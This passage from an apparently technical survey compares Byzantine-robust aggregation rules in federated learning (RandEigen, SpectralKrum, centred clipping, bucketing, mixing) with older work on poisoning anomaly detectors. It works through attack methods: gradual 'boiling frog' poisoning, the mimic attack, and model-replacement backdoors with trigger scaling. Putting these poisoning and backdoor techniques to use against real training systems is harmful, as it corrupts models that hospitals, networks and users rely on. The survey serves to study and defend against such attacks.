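| Sentiment | 44.8 | 43.7 | 92.7 | 92.5 |

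Aggregation took about 2 seconds per round on MNIST, compared with 37 for the filter in blocks. RandEigen still worked when up to a third of the clients were Byzantine.

Lee and colleagues attribute this success to both the absence of blocks and the new stopping rule. The calculation for 100 clients suggests that the stopping rule may have mattered more. HiDRA was also in some ways an easy attack to defend against, because its developers built it to exploit a fixed threshold and all its Byzantine clients send the same vector. The experiments don't show how RandEigen would perform against an attacker who targets its stopping rule.

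Its proven guarantee is also much weaker than its results. The proof requires fewer than one in twelve clients to be Byzantine and limits the expected error to

$$\sqrt{20}\left(\frac2\varepsilon + 2\right)$$

times the honest updates' standard deviation in their widest direction. This is about 116 when one client in twelve is Byzantine and about 903 when one in a hundred is. The bound doesn't depend on $d$, but it gets worse as the number of attackers falls, although their task should get harder. At 1% Byzantine and a million parameters, the coordinate-wise rules' $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$ is only 100, ignoring constants. The new bound becomes the better one only above roughly 80 million parameters.

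### Learning the normal directions from past rounds

If one round has too few updates for the server to identify the normal directions, it can use earlier rounds. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the last 50 or so aggregates and applies PCA to find a few dozen directions in which training usually moves. The server projects new updates onto these directions, runs Krum on the projections, and discards any selected update with too large a component outside these directions.

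This is almost the same calculation that Lakhina, Crovella and Diot used for network traffic in 2004, with a normal subspace, a residual and a threshold. *SpectralKrum* does not mention network anomaly detectors in its review of related work, so this may be another independent rediscovery. One of the attacks it tests gradually turns the subspace by influencing the stored aggregates, which resembles the poisoning of those detectors.

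Tripathi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with very different data on each client. It was competitive with eight other defences against that attack and against others that tried to steer the model in a fixed direction. It had little advantage against Byzantine clients that trained on wrong labels or used a Min-Max attack. These clients' updates lay largely within the normal subspace and left no unusual residual.

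## Small biases that accumulate over time

An attacker who takes part in many rounds can repeat a small shift in the same direction, as in the slow attack on SpectralKrum's subspace. Anomaly detectors that learn continuously face the same danger, because the inputs they have already accepted affect which ones they accept next. Researchers had analysed this problem before federated learning existed.

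### How fast an attacker can move a detector's centre

The centroid detector that Kloft and Laskov studied flags every point further than $r$ from its centre $c$. Suppose it also learns only from points it doesn't flag. An attacker who wants it to accept a distant malicious request can't train it on that request, but can send points on the edge of the accepted region, at $c + ra$, where $a$ is a vector of length 1 pointing towards the request. Each point moves the centre and the edge slightly towards the request, so the next point can lie a little further out.

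The speed of this attack depends on how the detector treats old data. Let $W$ be the number of points it starts with, and let $D_i$ be the distance, in units of $r$, that the centre has moved after $i$ hostile points. If the detector keeps all its data, the $k$-th hostile point makes up a share $1/(W+k)$ of the total, so

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{W+k} \;\le\; \ln\!\Big(1+\frac iW\Big).$$

If the detector has a fixed window of $W$ points and each new point replaces a randomly chosen old one, every hostile point moves the centre by $r/W$ on average, and

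$$D_i = \frac iW.$$

The table shows how many hostile points the attacker needs when $W = 100$.

| Distance to move the centre | All data kept | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 172 | 100 |
| 3 radii | 1,909 | 300 |
| 10 radii | 2.2 million | 1,000 |

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph found the exponential growth in the middle column in 2006 and considered it good news for defenders. Kloft and Laskov showed that it disappears once the detector discards old data. However, a detector that keeps all its data adapts more and more slowly to changes in normal traffic.

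Other ways of choosing which point to remove don't help much. Removing the oldest point is somewhat worse than the fixed-window case above, although Kloft and Laskov treat the two as essentially equivalent. The points that leave the window lie behind the moving centre, so the attacker needs only about 170 points to cover three radii. Removing the stored point nearest to the new one preserves more variety, but in simulations the centre still moved at a steady rate, which rose with the number of dimensions. On real web requests, with 250 stored points and 20 known exploits as targets, the attack ran at about half the speed of $i/W$, but no exploit required more than about 88 hostile points.

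### When honest data pull the centre back

These calculations assume that the attacker supplies every new point. Suppose instead that the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ and the rest are honest points scattered around the original centre. When the centre has moved by $D$ radii, a hostile point pushes it a further $1/W$ and an average honest point pulls it back by $D/W$. The two effects balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, so the expected displacement never exceeds

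$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by only 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts.

The proof assumes that honest points are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that none lies further than $r$ from the original centre, and that the detector learns from all of them. The last assumption is unrealistic because a centre that has moved will reject some honest points on the far side, which weakens the pull back. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a detector that returns to a safe state whenever its rate of false alarms exceeds $\alpha$. If honest points are also distributed symmetrically, the limit becomes

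$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)},$$

which is 0.058 radii for $\nu = 5\%$ and $\alpha = 0.5\%$. To measure false alarms reliably, they suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, before training on it.

The assumption of a fixed distribution remains, even though the reason for using a window is that normal traffic can change. If it drifts, honest points no longer pull the centre back to where it started, and an attacker may be able to push the centre in the direction of the drift.

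The limit was accurate in tests on recorded web traffic, where the exploits lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. According to the formula, an attacker would need to supply 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. For one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. Such a share is a lot of traffic on a popular website, but perhaps not on a small one.

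### Boiling frogs

Rubinstein and colleagues also tried a gradual version of their attack on the PCA traffic detector, which they called Boiling Frog after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up. The attacker increased traffic by 5% from one week to the next for three weeks, and then had a 50% chance of evading detection, compared with 24% for the one-week attack with 10% extra traffic. If the weekly increases compound, traffic in the third week was about 16% above its original level, but no week looked very different from the one before. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, by the same group, reported that gradual poisoning greatly reduces the extra traffic an attacker needs and takes only moderately longer.

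Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues used the same metaphor for an attack on network coordinate systems, which are much closer to federated learning. Their paper, *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, extends a 2009 conference paper. Network coordinate systems give every computer in a network a position, so that the distance between two computers' positions predicts how long a message takes to travel from one to the other and back. File-sharing programs can use the positions to find nearby peers. Each computer regularly contacts others, measures the delay, receives their reported positions and adjusts its own. No central server checks the reports.

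A computer that reports random positions can disrupt such a system, so other researchers had added filters. One compares each report with recent ones and rejects outliers by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of values is given their normal variation. In the frog-boiling attack, a hostile computer instead shifts its reported position by a small step $\delta$ each time, always in the same direction. Each report looks plausible and, once accepted, becomes part of the history that the filter uses to judge the next one.

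Chan-Tin and colleagues tested this on roughly 400 computers around the world. Without an attack, the median error in predicted delays was 12%. When 11% of the computers were hostile and moved by 2 milliseconds per report, the error rose to 25% in just over six hours. Random reports from the same share of computers had caused a 23% error in a system with no filter, so the filter gave practically no protection. After almost 15 hours, even 5% of computers could raise the error above 50%.

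The attack worked best with intermediate steps. With steps of $\delta = 2$ it took four hours to have an effect, and with steps of 5 or 10 it took two. After sixteen hours, the error was about 60% for steps of 10 but only 40% for steps of 50 or 100. The attack failed with steps of 250.

Two stronger defences also failed. One used a Kalman filter, a statistical method that predicts each computer's next error from its past errors, with settings learned by a trusted 8% of the network. Hostile computers pushed half of the remaining computers in one direction and half in the opposite direction. With 20% of computers hostile, the two halves moved apart until a computer was on average 2.2 times as far from the centre of the other half as from the centre of its own. The median error hardly changed, so an operator watching it would not have noticed the attack. The other defence, Veracity, has seven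 witnesses check each reported position and accepts it if at least four find the error small enough. With 15% of computers hostile, the corresponding ratio reached 3, and no check failed.

### Why past aggregates are not enough

Federated learning models have a similar weakness. Suppose Byzantine clients add a bias of $0.1\sigma$ to one parameter's aggregate in every round, and the error function is nearly flat in that direction. With step size $\gamma$, the bias moves the parameter by $100\gamma\sigma$ in 1,000 rounds. The errors of 100 honest clients partly cancel out, so they move it by only about $3\gamma\sigma$ over the same period.

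If the error function curves upwards, its gradient pulls the parameter back towards the minimum, much as honest points pull back the detector's centre. For a quadratic function with curvature $\mu$, the gradient at distance $x$ from the minimum is $\mu x$, so a constant bias $b$ in the gradient holds the parameter at a distance $b/\mu$, which is larger when the curvature is smaller.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a wide class of methods cannot prevent this. Their proof again compares two worlds that look the same to the server. Take a model with one parameter $x$:

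- In one world every client is honest, and the error function is $\frac\mu2x^2 - \sigma\sqrt p\,x$. Each client's gradient is usually $\mu x$, but with a small probability $p$ it is $\mu x - \sigma/\sqrt p$. The best model is at $x = \sigma\sqrt p/\mu$.
- In the other world the error function is $\frac\mu2x^2$, and every honest gradient is exactly $\mu x$. Byzantine clients send $\mu x - \sigma/\sqrt p$ as often as that value would have appeared in the first world. The best model is at $x = 0$.

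The server receives the same values in both worlds, so it can't tell them apart no matter how many rounds it runs. With $p$ set to a sixth of the Byzantine share $\varepsilon$, in at least one world the model's error stays above the minimum by an amount of order $\varepsilon\sigma^2/\mu$.

But the worlds differ in who sends the rare value. Suppose there are 100 clients, $p$ is 1% and training lasts 1,000 rounds. If everyone is honest, each client sends the rare value about ten times. If six clients are Byzantine, each of them sends it about 167 times and the others never do. A server that tracks individual clients can easily tell these cases apart.

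The theorem therefore covers every method that would give the same result if the clients swapped names between rounds. These methods include the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, as well as methods that store only past aggregates, such as SpectralKrum.

Tracking clients helps only if the same clients stay Byzantine. If a different set could be Byzantine in each round, the lower bound would apply to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance so that attackers cannot keep changing identity. This is reasonable for a group of hospitals but much less useful for phones, which seldom take part more than once.

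A few earlier methods did track clients. One from 2018, by Dan Alistarh, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Jerry Li, works only for convex error functions. A later extension handles non-convex ones but assumes gradient noise never exceeds a fixed limit, which rules out even normally distributed noise.

### Momentum at the clients

The solution that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed needs no list of suspects. Each client sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of its latest gradient. If $g_{i,t}$ is client $i$'s gradient in round $t$, it sends

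$$M_{i,t} = \beta M_{i,t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t},$$

where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. The server then applies an ordinary aggregation rule to these vectors. Momentum was already a common way to speed up training, but here its purpose is to reduce the differences between honest clients.

An honest client's errors in different rounds are independent and partly cancel in the average. After many rounds, the standard deviation falls from $\sigma$ to $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$. A Byzantine shift that always points the same way doesn't cancel. The table shows how a constant shift of $1\sigma$, as in *A Little Is Enough*, would compare with the honest spread.

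| $\beta$ | Rounds averaged, roughly | Standard deviation of honest vectors | Shift of $1\sigma$, in honest standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $\sigma$ | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | $0.23\sigma$ | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | $0.07\sigma$ | 14 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | $0.02\sigma$ | 45 |

Byzantine clients can still hide by making smaller shifts, but with $\beta = 0.99$ they have only about a fourteenth as much room.

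The averaging has to happen before aggregation. If the server instead averages its aggregates over time, they already contain the Byzantine bias, and the method still gives the same result when clients swap identities.

With client momentum and a suitable aggregation rule, the average squared length of the gradient over $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac dT\Big(\frac1n+\varepsilon\Big)}.$$

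This error bound approaches zero as training continues, whereas the error of the methods the lower bound covers does not. Byzantine clients can still slow training down. Ignoring constants, if 10 of 100 clients are Byzantine, training needs 11 times as many rounds to reach the same bound as with none.

### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with a new aggregation rule, centred clipping. The server starts from a reference point $v$, by default the previous round's aggregate, and shortens any client's difference from $v$ that is longer than a radius $\tau$:

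$$v \;\leftarrow\; v + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (M_i - v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|M_i - v\|}\Big).$$

With centred clipping, no client can move the result by more than $\tau/n$ in one step. Suppose the values are again 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 100 and 100, with the reference $v = 1.2$ and $\tau = 0.5$. The honest values' differences from $v$ cancel out and each 100 counts as 0.5 above $v$, so the result is $1.2 + 1/7 \approx 1.34$. If the server repeats the step until the result stops changing, it reaches 1.4. The Huber rule gave the same answer with the same threshold, because each step of centred clipping moves towards the minimum of the Huber loss.

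This is also the limit that Kloft and Laskov derived for their detector. Two of the seven values are hostile, so $\nu/(1-\nu) = 2/5$, and the centre moves by two fifths of the radius, from 1.2 to 1.4. Their detector rejects points farther from the centre than the radius, whereas centred clipping moves them to exactly that distance, which is where a clever attacker would place them to get past the detector.

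The rule takes about as much computation as averaging. Karimireddy and colleagues also describe it as compatible with secure aggregation, since a single step needs only a sum of clipped vectors. The server would still need a way to check that clients had clipped their vectors, which it cannot see.

The proven guarantee for centred clipping is weak. It holds only if at most a tenth of the clients are Byzantine, and its bound on the squared error is $4{,}000\,\varepsilon$ times the typical squared distance between honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce this constant, and the rule performed much better in practice. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, of which 5 were Byzantine, or 11 for the attack from *Fall of Empires*. Momentum generally improved every rule they tested. With momentum, centred clipping came very close to the accuracy of training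 without an attack, even against the small shifts of *A Little Is Enough*.

### Momentum with older rules

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault had independently found in experiments that client momentum helps against small shifts, but they didn't prove why. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) gave a proof for several older rules in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, including the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and a variant of Krum. The distance between each rule's output and the honest vectors' average is at most a fixed multiple of the largest distance between two honest vectors. With the right settings, the honest clients' momentums move closer together during training, so the attacker can shift the output less.

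Their guarantee holds whenever fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, and the server doesn't need to know how noisy the gradients are, which centred clipping requires to set its radius. A larger $\beta$ brings honest clients' updates closer together, but it also gives more weight to old gradients, which clients computed for earlier versions of the model. The proof balances these two effects by bringing $\beta$ closer to 1 as the step size shrinks.

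The rules also differ in speed. When very few clients are Byzantine, the bound for the trimmed mean improves as more clients join, as it does for ordinary averaging, while the bounds for the geometric median and the Krum variant get worse. By these bounds, ignoring constants, those two rules need about 625 times as many rounds as the trimmed mean with 25 clients. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that this is because they pick a central vector instead of averaging, although part of the gap may come from the proof.

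The 1,512 experiments varied the aggregation rule, the attack and the momentum coefficient $\beta$. In the main ones, 5 of 15 clients were Byzantine on MNIST and 5 of 25 on CIFAR-10. With $\beta = 0.99$, the rules covered by the theorem reached about the same accuracy as plain averaging did without an attack. Without momentum, the same rules could lose much of their accuracy, for instance under the *A Little Is Enough* attack. Momentum alone was not enough, since on CIFAR-10 a rule that discards the longest vectors, which the theorem does not cover, did equally badly with and without it.

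Raising $\beta$ to 0.99 protected centred clipping against small shifts but made it much worse against clients that trained on wrong labels, though it could do well against them with $\beta = 0.9$. These guarantees also assume that honest clients have similar data, because momentum averages away random noise but not lasting differences between clients.

### Attacks that use the history

Attackers can also exploit the reference point that centred clipping uses. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) redesigns the attacks from *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires* to get around this defence. In the new attack, Byzantine clients locate the reference point from the aggregated momentum that the server broadcasts.

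XFED, the 2026 attack without collusion, sets a limit on each client's shift that also depends on the history of training. This resembles the reasoning behind frog-boiling, where false reports must not change faster than honest ones do. Researchers are still developing defenses against poisoning that changes over time. *EnCAgg* (2026), for example, proposes a clustering method against "dynamic model poisoning".

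### Separate lines of work

Kloft and Laskov's work on gradual poisoning of detectors extended the 2006 analysis by Nelson and Joseph, who also helped develop the attacks on PCA. Chan-Tin and colleagues cite an earlier paper by members of that group on the security of machine learning, but not the Boiling Frog attack or Kloft and Laskov's work. They thank a colleague for suggesting the name of their attack, so the two groups probably chose the same metaphor independently.

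Karimireddy and colleagues cite none of these studies. They trace attacks coupled across rounds to *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires*, and Farhadkhani and colleagues start from the same two papers. The idea that small biases accumulate therefore seems to have arisen again in federated learning, though some researchers in the field did know of the older work. *FLTrust* (2020), a defence for federated learning, cites the ANTIDOTE paper, and *A Survey on Secure and Private Federated Learning Using Blockchain* (2023) describes frog-boiling as a limitation of anomaly detection.

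## Honest clients that look like outliers

Client momentum does not remove heterogeneity, the lasting differences that arise because clients hold different data. A children's hospital and a veterans' hospital would compute different gradients even if each used every record it had.

To measure heterogeneity, let $g_i$ be the gradient that client $i$ would compute from all its data, and let $\bar g$ be the average of these gradients over the honest clients. The heterogeneity is at most $\zeta$ if, for every setting of the model's parameters,

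$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|g_i - \bar g\|^2 \le \zeta^2.$$

The noise $\sigma$ shrinks when clients use more data per round, but $\zeta$ does not.

### Errors with no attacker present

Suppose ten honest hospitals train a model together. For one parameter, seven of them send 1 and the other three, which treat an unusual group of patients, send 6. The average is 2.5, but the median and Krum both output 1. With either of these two rules, the three hospitals have no influence on the result, which would be the same if they sent 600.

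Anomaly detectors make the same mistake when they flag rare but legitimate data, such as traffic from a yearly backup. If a method such as that of Cretu and colleagues also removes these data from the training set, the detector never learns that they are normal.

Some robust estimators can ignore almost half of the clients even when all of them are honest. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, consider an odd number of clients that each send 1 or −1, split almost evenly. If 11 send 1 and 10 send −1, the average is about 0.05, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all output 1.

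They also trained a classifier on handwritten digits without any attackers. Each digit had about half as many examples as the one before, so the most common had 500 times as many as the rarest, and they sorted the examples by label before dividing them among clients. Averaging classified 98.8% of test images correctly, compared with 89.9% for Krum, 82.6% for the geometric median and 80.4% for the coordinate-wise median. When clients had similar data, all three robust rules reached about 98%.

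These losses are worse than they look because the test images were just as unevenly distributed. The two most common digits made up about 75% of the test images, and the three most common about 88%. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that models trained with the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

### More room for attackers

Heterogeneity also helps attackers, because hostile updates are harder to detect when honest ones are widely spread. In the hospital example, an attacker can send any value from 1 to 6 without leaving the honest range.

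Momentum is also less useful here. If lasting differences between clients contribute as much variance as the noise, $\beta = 0.99$ reduces the standard deviation of honest updates only from $1.41\sigma$ to about $1.00\sigma$. Without those differences, it would reduce the standard deviation from $\sigma$ to $0.07\sigma$.

Karimireddy and colleagues designed an attack called mimic that exploits differences among honest clients' updates. All Byzantine clients copy the same honest client's update, which gives that client's data too much weight. The server cannot filter out the copies without also filtering out the original. To choose a target, the attacker uses roughly the first pass through the data to find the direction in which honest updates vary most, then picks the client furthest along it.

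If ten honest clients send 1 and ten send −1, a single Byzantine client that copies one of them decides whether the median is 1 or −1. The same client moves the average by about 0.05. This kind of copying is called the mimic attack. In a test of it on MNIST with 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, and data sorted by label, accuracy was 92.7% with averaging, 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum.

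### The smallest achievable error

No aggregation rule can avoid this problem entirely. The proof by Karimireddy and colleagues compares two worlds, using a model with one parameter $x$:

- In one world every client is honest. A share $\varepsilon$ of them has unusual data, with the error function $\frac\mu2x^2 - \frac{\zeta}{\sqrt\varepsilon}x$, and the rest have $\frac\mu2x^2$. The best model for all of them is at $x = \zeta\sqrt\varepsilon/\mu$.
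- In the other world the clients in that share are Byzantine and pretend to have the unusual data. The best model for the honest clients is at $x = 0$.

The server receives the same messages in both worlds, so it must output the same $x$. In at least one of them, the gradient of the honest clients' average error function therefore satisfies

$$\|\nabla\|^2 \ge \frac{\varepsilon\,\zeta^2}{4},$$

and the model's error exceeds the minimum by an amount of order $\varepsilon\zeta^2/\mu$. With a tenth of the clients Byzantine, the gradient that remains has a length of at least $0.16\,\zeta$.

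In the earlier proof about small biases that accumulate, a server could tell the two worlds apart by tracking which clients sent the rare values. Tracking clients doesn't help here, because the same clients send the same unusual gradients in every round of both worlds. More rounds and more data per client don't help either.

The bound allows one exception. A model with enough parameters may be able to fit every honest client's data at once, so that all their gradients shrink to zero at the same point. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the true optimum if the honest gradients' spread is at most $B$ times the length of their average, with $B^2 < 1/(60c\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the Byzantine share and $c$ depends on the aggregation rule. Even if $c$ were 1, a Byzantine share of 10% would require $B$ to be below 0.41, which is demanding. They found that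 $B$ fell as they made their network larger. A larger network cannot help, however, if clients need different outputs for the same input.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a repair that works with any existing rule. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It shuffles the updates at random.
2. It divides them into groups, or buckets, of $s$ updates each.
3. It averages the updates in each bucket.
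4. It applies the aggregation rule to these averages.

With $s = 2$, the ten hospitals form five pairs. In two thirds of the possible shuffles, the three unusual hospitals land in different pairs, so the pair averages are 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 1 and 1, with a median of 3.5. In the other third, two of them share a pair and the median is 1. The output is wrong in every round, but over many rounds it averages about 2.67, close to the true mean of 2.5.

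Chen, Su and Xu had also averaged within groups before taking a median, but they did so to reduce noise and fixed the groups before training. Reshuffling matters here because it gives unusual clients new partners in each round.

The table shows MNIST accuracy in percent with data sorted by label. The first two result columns are for the uneven digits without attackers, and the last two are for the mimic attack.

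| Rule | No attack | No attack, buckets of 2 | Mimic | Mimic, buckets of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Centred clipping hardly needed the repair, perhaps partly because it is identical to averaging when every update lies within its radius. It does less well against distant hostile updates. Wang and colleagues calculated that, with a suitable radius and hostile updates that all point the same way, its squared error can be $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the spread of the honest updates. That is a third of the spread when a fifth of the clients are Byzantine.

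Buckets make a rule less tolerant of Byzantine clients, as the fixed groups of Chen, Su and Xu do. Putting $s$ updates in each bucket divides the variance between honest inputs by $s$ but can multiply the Byzantine share of inputs by $s$. Wang and colleagues point out that buckets of two can reduce a rule's breakdown point from one half to one quarter.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, criticised bucketing's reliance on luck, since an unfavourable shuffle can spread the Byzantine clients over many buckets. Their alternative involves no randomness:

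1. For each update, the server finds the $n-f$ updates closest to it, counting the update itself.
2. It replaces the update with the average of these.
3. It applies the aggregation rule to the $n$ new vectors.

This takes on the order of $dn^2$ steps, about as many as Krum. Byzantine updates can enter an honest client's average, but there are at most $f$ of them, and they must be at least as close as the honest updates they displace. Allouah and colleagues used this to prove that mixing changes a rule's robustness coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most

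$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

They also showed that if clients compute exact gradients, training reaches a point where the squared gradient norm is at most $4\kappa\zeta^2$, plus a term that shrinks to zero as training continues. With one Byzantine client among 100, mixing lowers the median's bound on $\kappa$ from 4.1 to 0.41. More generally, mixing gives the median and Krum an error of order $\varepsilon\zeta^2$, which is the best possible order, as long as the Byzantine share stays clearly below one half.

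The table shows what happens to the ten hospitals, whose true average is 2.5, when the server allows for different numbers of Byzantine clients.

| Rule | $f=1$ | $f=2$ | $f=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median or Krum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, $f$ dropped from each end | 2.25 | 1.83 | 1 |
| Median or Krum after mixing | 2.11 | 1.63 | 1 |

Allouah and colleagues tested mixing on MNIST with 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, and very different data on each client. They used five attacks, including mimic, small shifts and reversed labels. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent under the attack that lowered it most. Without an attack, averaging reached 98%.

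| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

These figures somewhat overstate performance because they record the highest accuracy reached at any point in training. Mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 81% under the small-shift attack, but it never failed badly, whereas every other method did under at least one attack.

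The theory does not explain this success. Once more than a ninth of the clients are Byzantine, $8f/(n-f)$ exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees no improvement. For the median with 4 Byzantine clients among 17, mixing raises the bound from 8.3 to 23. Wang and colleagues also describe mixing as helpful against small Byzantine shares. The experiments suggest the bound is loose.

Neither paper cites research on anomaly detectors, so neither repair seems to come from it. Allouah and colleagues note that bucketing resembles median-of-means, and they cite a 1985 paper by Peter Rousseeuw as a source for the rule that averages the tightest group of updates.

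### Krum in two recent experiments

Recent tests seem to disagree about how well Krum copes with heterogeneity. In their tests of SpectralKrum, Tripathi and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients so unevenly that some had only a few of the ten classes. The server picked ten clients per round. Averaged over all training rounds, Krum's accuracy was between 26% and 28% under every attack they tried, and about 27% with no attack. Without an attack, the coordinate-wise median averaged 48%, the trimmed mean 55% and the geometric median 58%.

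Attacks made almost no difference to Krum's accuracy, so its low accuracy must come mainly from how it treats honest clients. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates, reached 52% without an attack. Most of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from relying on one client, whose data may cover only a few classes.

In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) found that only Krum withstood poisoning. Their four clients represented airlines training a model to predict how many more flights an engine can make before it fails. Each client had simulated data from 50 engines. Two clients had engines with one kind of fault, and the other two had engines with two kinds. In the hardest test, two clients multiplied their updates by −10. The table shows the typical prediction error in flight cycles.

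| Rule | No attack | Two of four clients hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 16.6 | 84.0 |
| Median or trimmed mean | 16.7 | 84.0 |
| Krum | 18.7 | 24.0 |

The median and trimmed mean failed because half of the clients were hostile, which is more than either can tolerate. With four clients, the median is the average of the middle two values, and so is the trimmed mean when it drops one value from each end. If the two honest clients send 1 and the two hostile ones send −10, the result is −4.5, so the model moves the wrong way.

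Krum had no guarantee here either, since it needs at least five clients to tolerate even one attacker. With four clients and $f = 1$, it compares each update only with its nearest neighbour. The attackers had multiplied two different updates by −10, which also put them ten times as far apart, so the honest pair was usually closer together and Krum usually chose an honest update. If the attackers had sent identical vectors, Krum would have chosen one of those.

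The test was also less heterogeneous than it seems. Both attackers came from the group whose engines had two kinds of fault, so the two honest clients had the same kind of data.

Tripathi and colleagues had at most three attackers among ten clients. Most rules withstood the attacks, so the rules differed mainly in how much honest information they kept. Mitra and colleagues let attackers make up half of the clients, so their results depended on whether a rule could exclude obviously hostile updates. Both studies found that Krum did worse than the median when nobody attacked.

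Mitra and colleagues repeated the test with six clients, two of them hostile. Krum's error was 20.6 and the median's was 37.3. The trimmed mean dropped only one value from each end, too few for two attackers, and its error was again 84.0.

### Fairness to unusual clients

When clients hold different kinds of data, a robust estimator can exclude the same clients throughout training, whereas random noise affects a different client in each round. A hospital that treats a rare disease may contribute to a model that never learns to recognise the disease. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that a strange-looking update may be a valuable source of specialised data. Average accuracy can hide this failure, as it did for the rare digits.

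One reply is that the repairs share influence more evenly. Karimireddy and colleagues recorded which of 20 clients Krum selected when a few of them trained on wrong labels. Without bucketing, Krum almost always chose a Byzantine client. With larger buckets, it chose more evenly among all the clients.

Another approach is to let clients have different models. Mitra and colleagues let each client keep its own final layers and share only the rest of the network. With no attackers, this reduced the error from 17.0 to 14.7 cycles for engines with one kind of fault, and from 18.9 to 15.4 for those with two. The benefit was much smaller on harder data, where each client's engines flew under six different conditions. The benefit also shrank when Krum aggregated the shared layers. With one hostile client, the error was 15.8 cycles with averaging and 17.6 with Krum, which discarded three of the four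 clients' contributions in every round.

Neither reply fully answers the objection, because a server that tolerates $f$ Byzantine clients may have to ignore an honest minority of the same size. When $f = 3$, the seven hospitals that send 1 could be the entire honest group. They agree exactly, so any rule with a finite robustness coefficient must output 1 and ignore the other three. Bucketing in pairs avoids this only because it no longer tolerates three Byzantine clients among ten. Setting $f = 1$ lets the three hospitals influence the model but removes the guarantee against two attackers. Hospitals that have checked one another's identity and records may reasonably accept that risk, but a service that any phone can join has less reason to accept it.

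## Backdoors that survive a well-estimated average

The guarantees for aggregation rules limit how far the aggregate can be from the honest average. Keeping backdoors out of the finished model is a separate goal. A backdoored image classifier might label green cars as birds but otherwise work normally.

### Why a small error is not enough

A linear classifier computes a score $w \cdot x$ for an input $x$ and decides by its sign. If ordinary inputs have almost no component along some unit vector $u$, an attacker can shift the weights by a small amount $a$ along $u$ and accuracy stays the same, because the score of an ordinary input changes by only $a\,(u \cdot x) \approx 0$. But if the attacker later adds a trigger $su$ to an input, the shift changes that input's score by about $as$. However small $a$ is, a large enough $s$ can reverse the decision. When the trigger's size is limited at each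 pixel, as it is by maximum brightness, the attacker can spread the trigger over many pixels. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels in a colour image has 75 values, so if each is at full brightness (a value of 1), a shift of 0.01 in each of their weights changes the score by 0.75.

Even a perfect aggregate may not remove a backdoor that is already in the model. A large network usually has many parameter settings that fit the honest data equally well, and some of them contain the backdoor. At such a setting the honest gradients are zero, so the model would not change even if the server computed their average exactly.

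Attackers of anomaly detectors also had narrow goals. The chaff in the ANTIDOTE study was meant to hide an attack along one flow, and Kloft and Laskov's attacker wanted the detector to accept one exploit. In their centroid detector, though, an exploit 0.1 radii outside the boundary cannot pass unless the centre moves at least 0.1 radii, so keeping the centre from moving that far also blocks the exploit. Neural networks have no comparably simple relation between their parameters and their decision on a given input.

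### Replacing the whole model

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, planted backdoors through federated averaging. Suppose the server adds a fraction $c$ of each client's change to the model:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + c\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_t).$$

With plain averaging, $c = 1/n$. The attacker trains a backdoored model $\theta^*$ on a mixture of normal and backdoor examples, then sends $\theta_t + (\theta^* - \theta_t)/c$. Late in training the honest changes nearly cancel out, so the new shared model is approximately $\theta^*$. Blanchard and colleagues used almost the same calculation to show that one client can control an average, but this attacker doesn't need to see the other updates.

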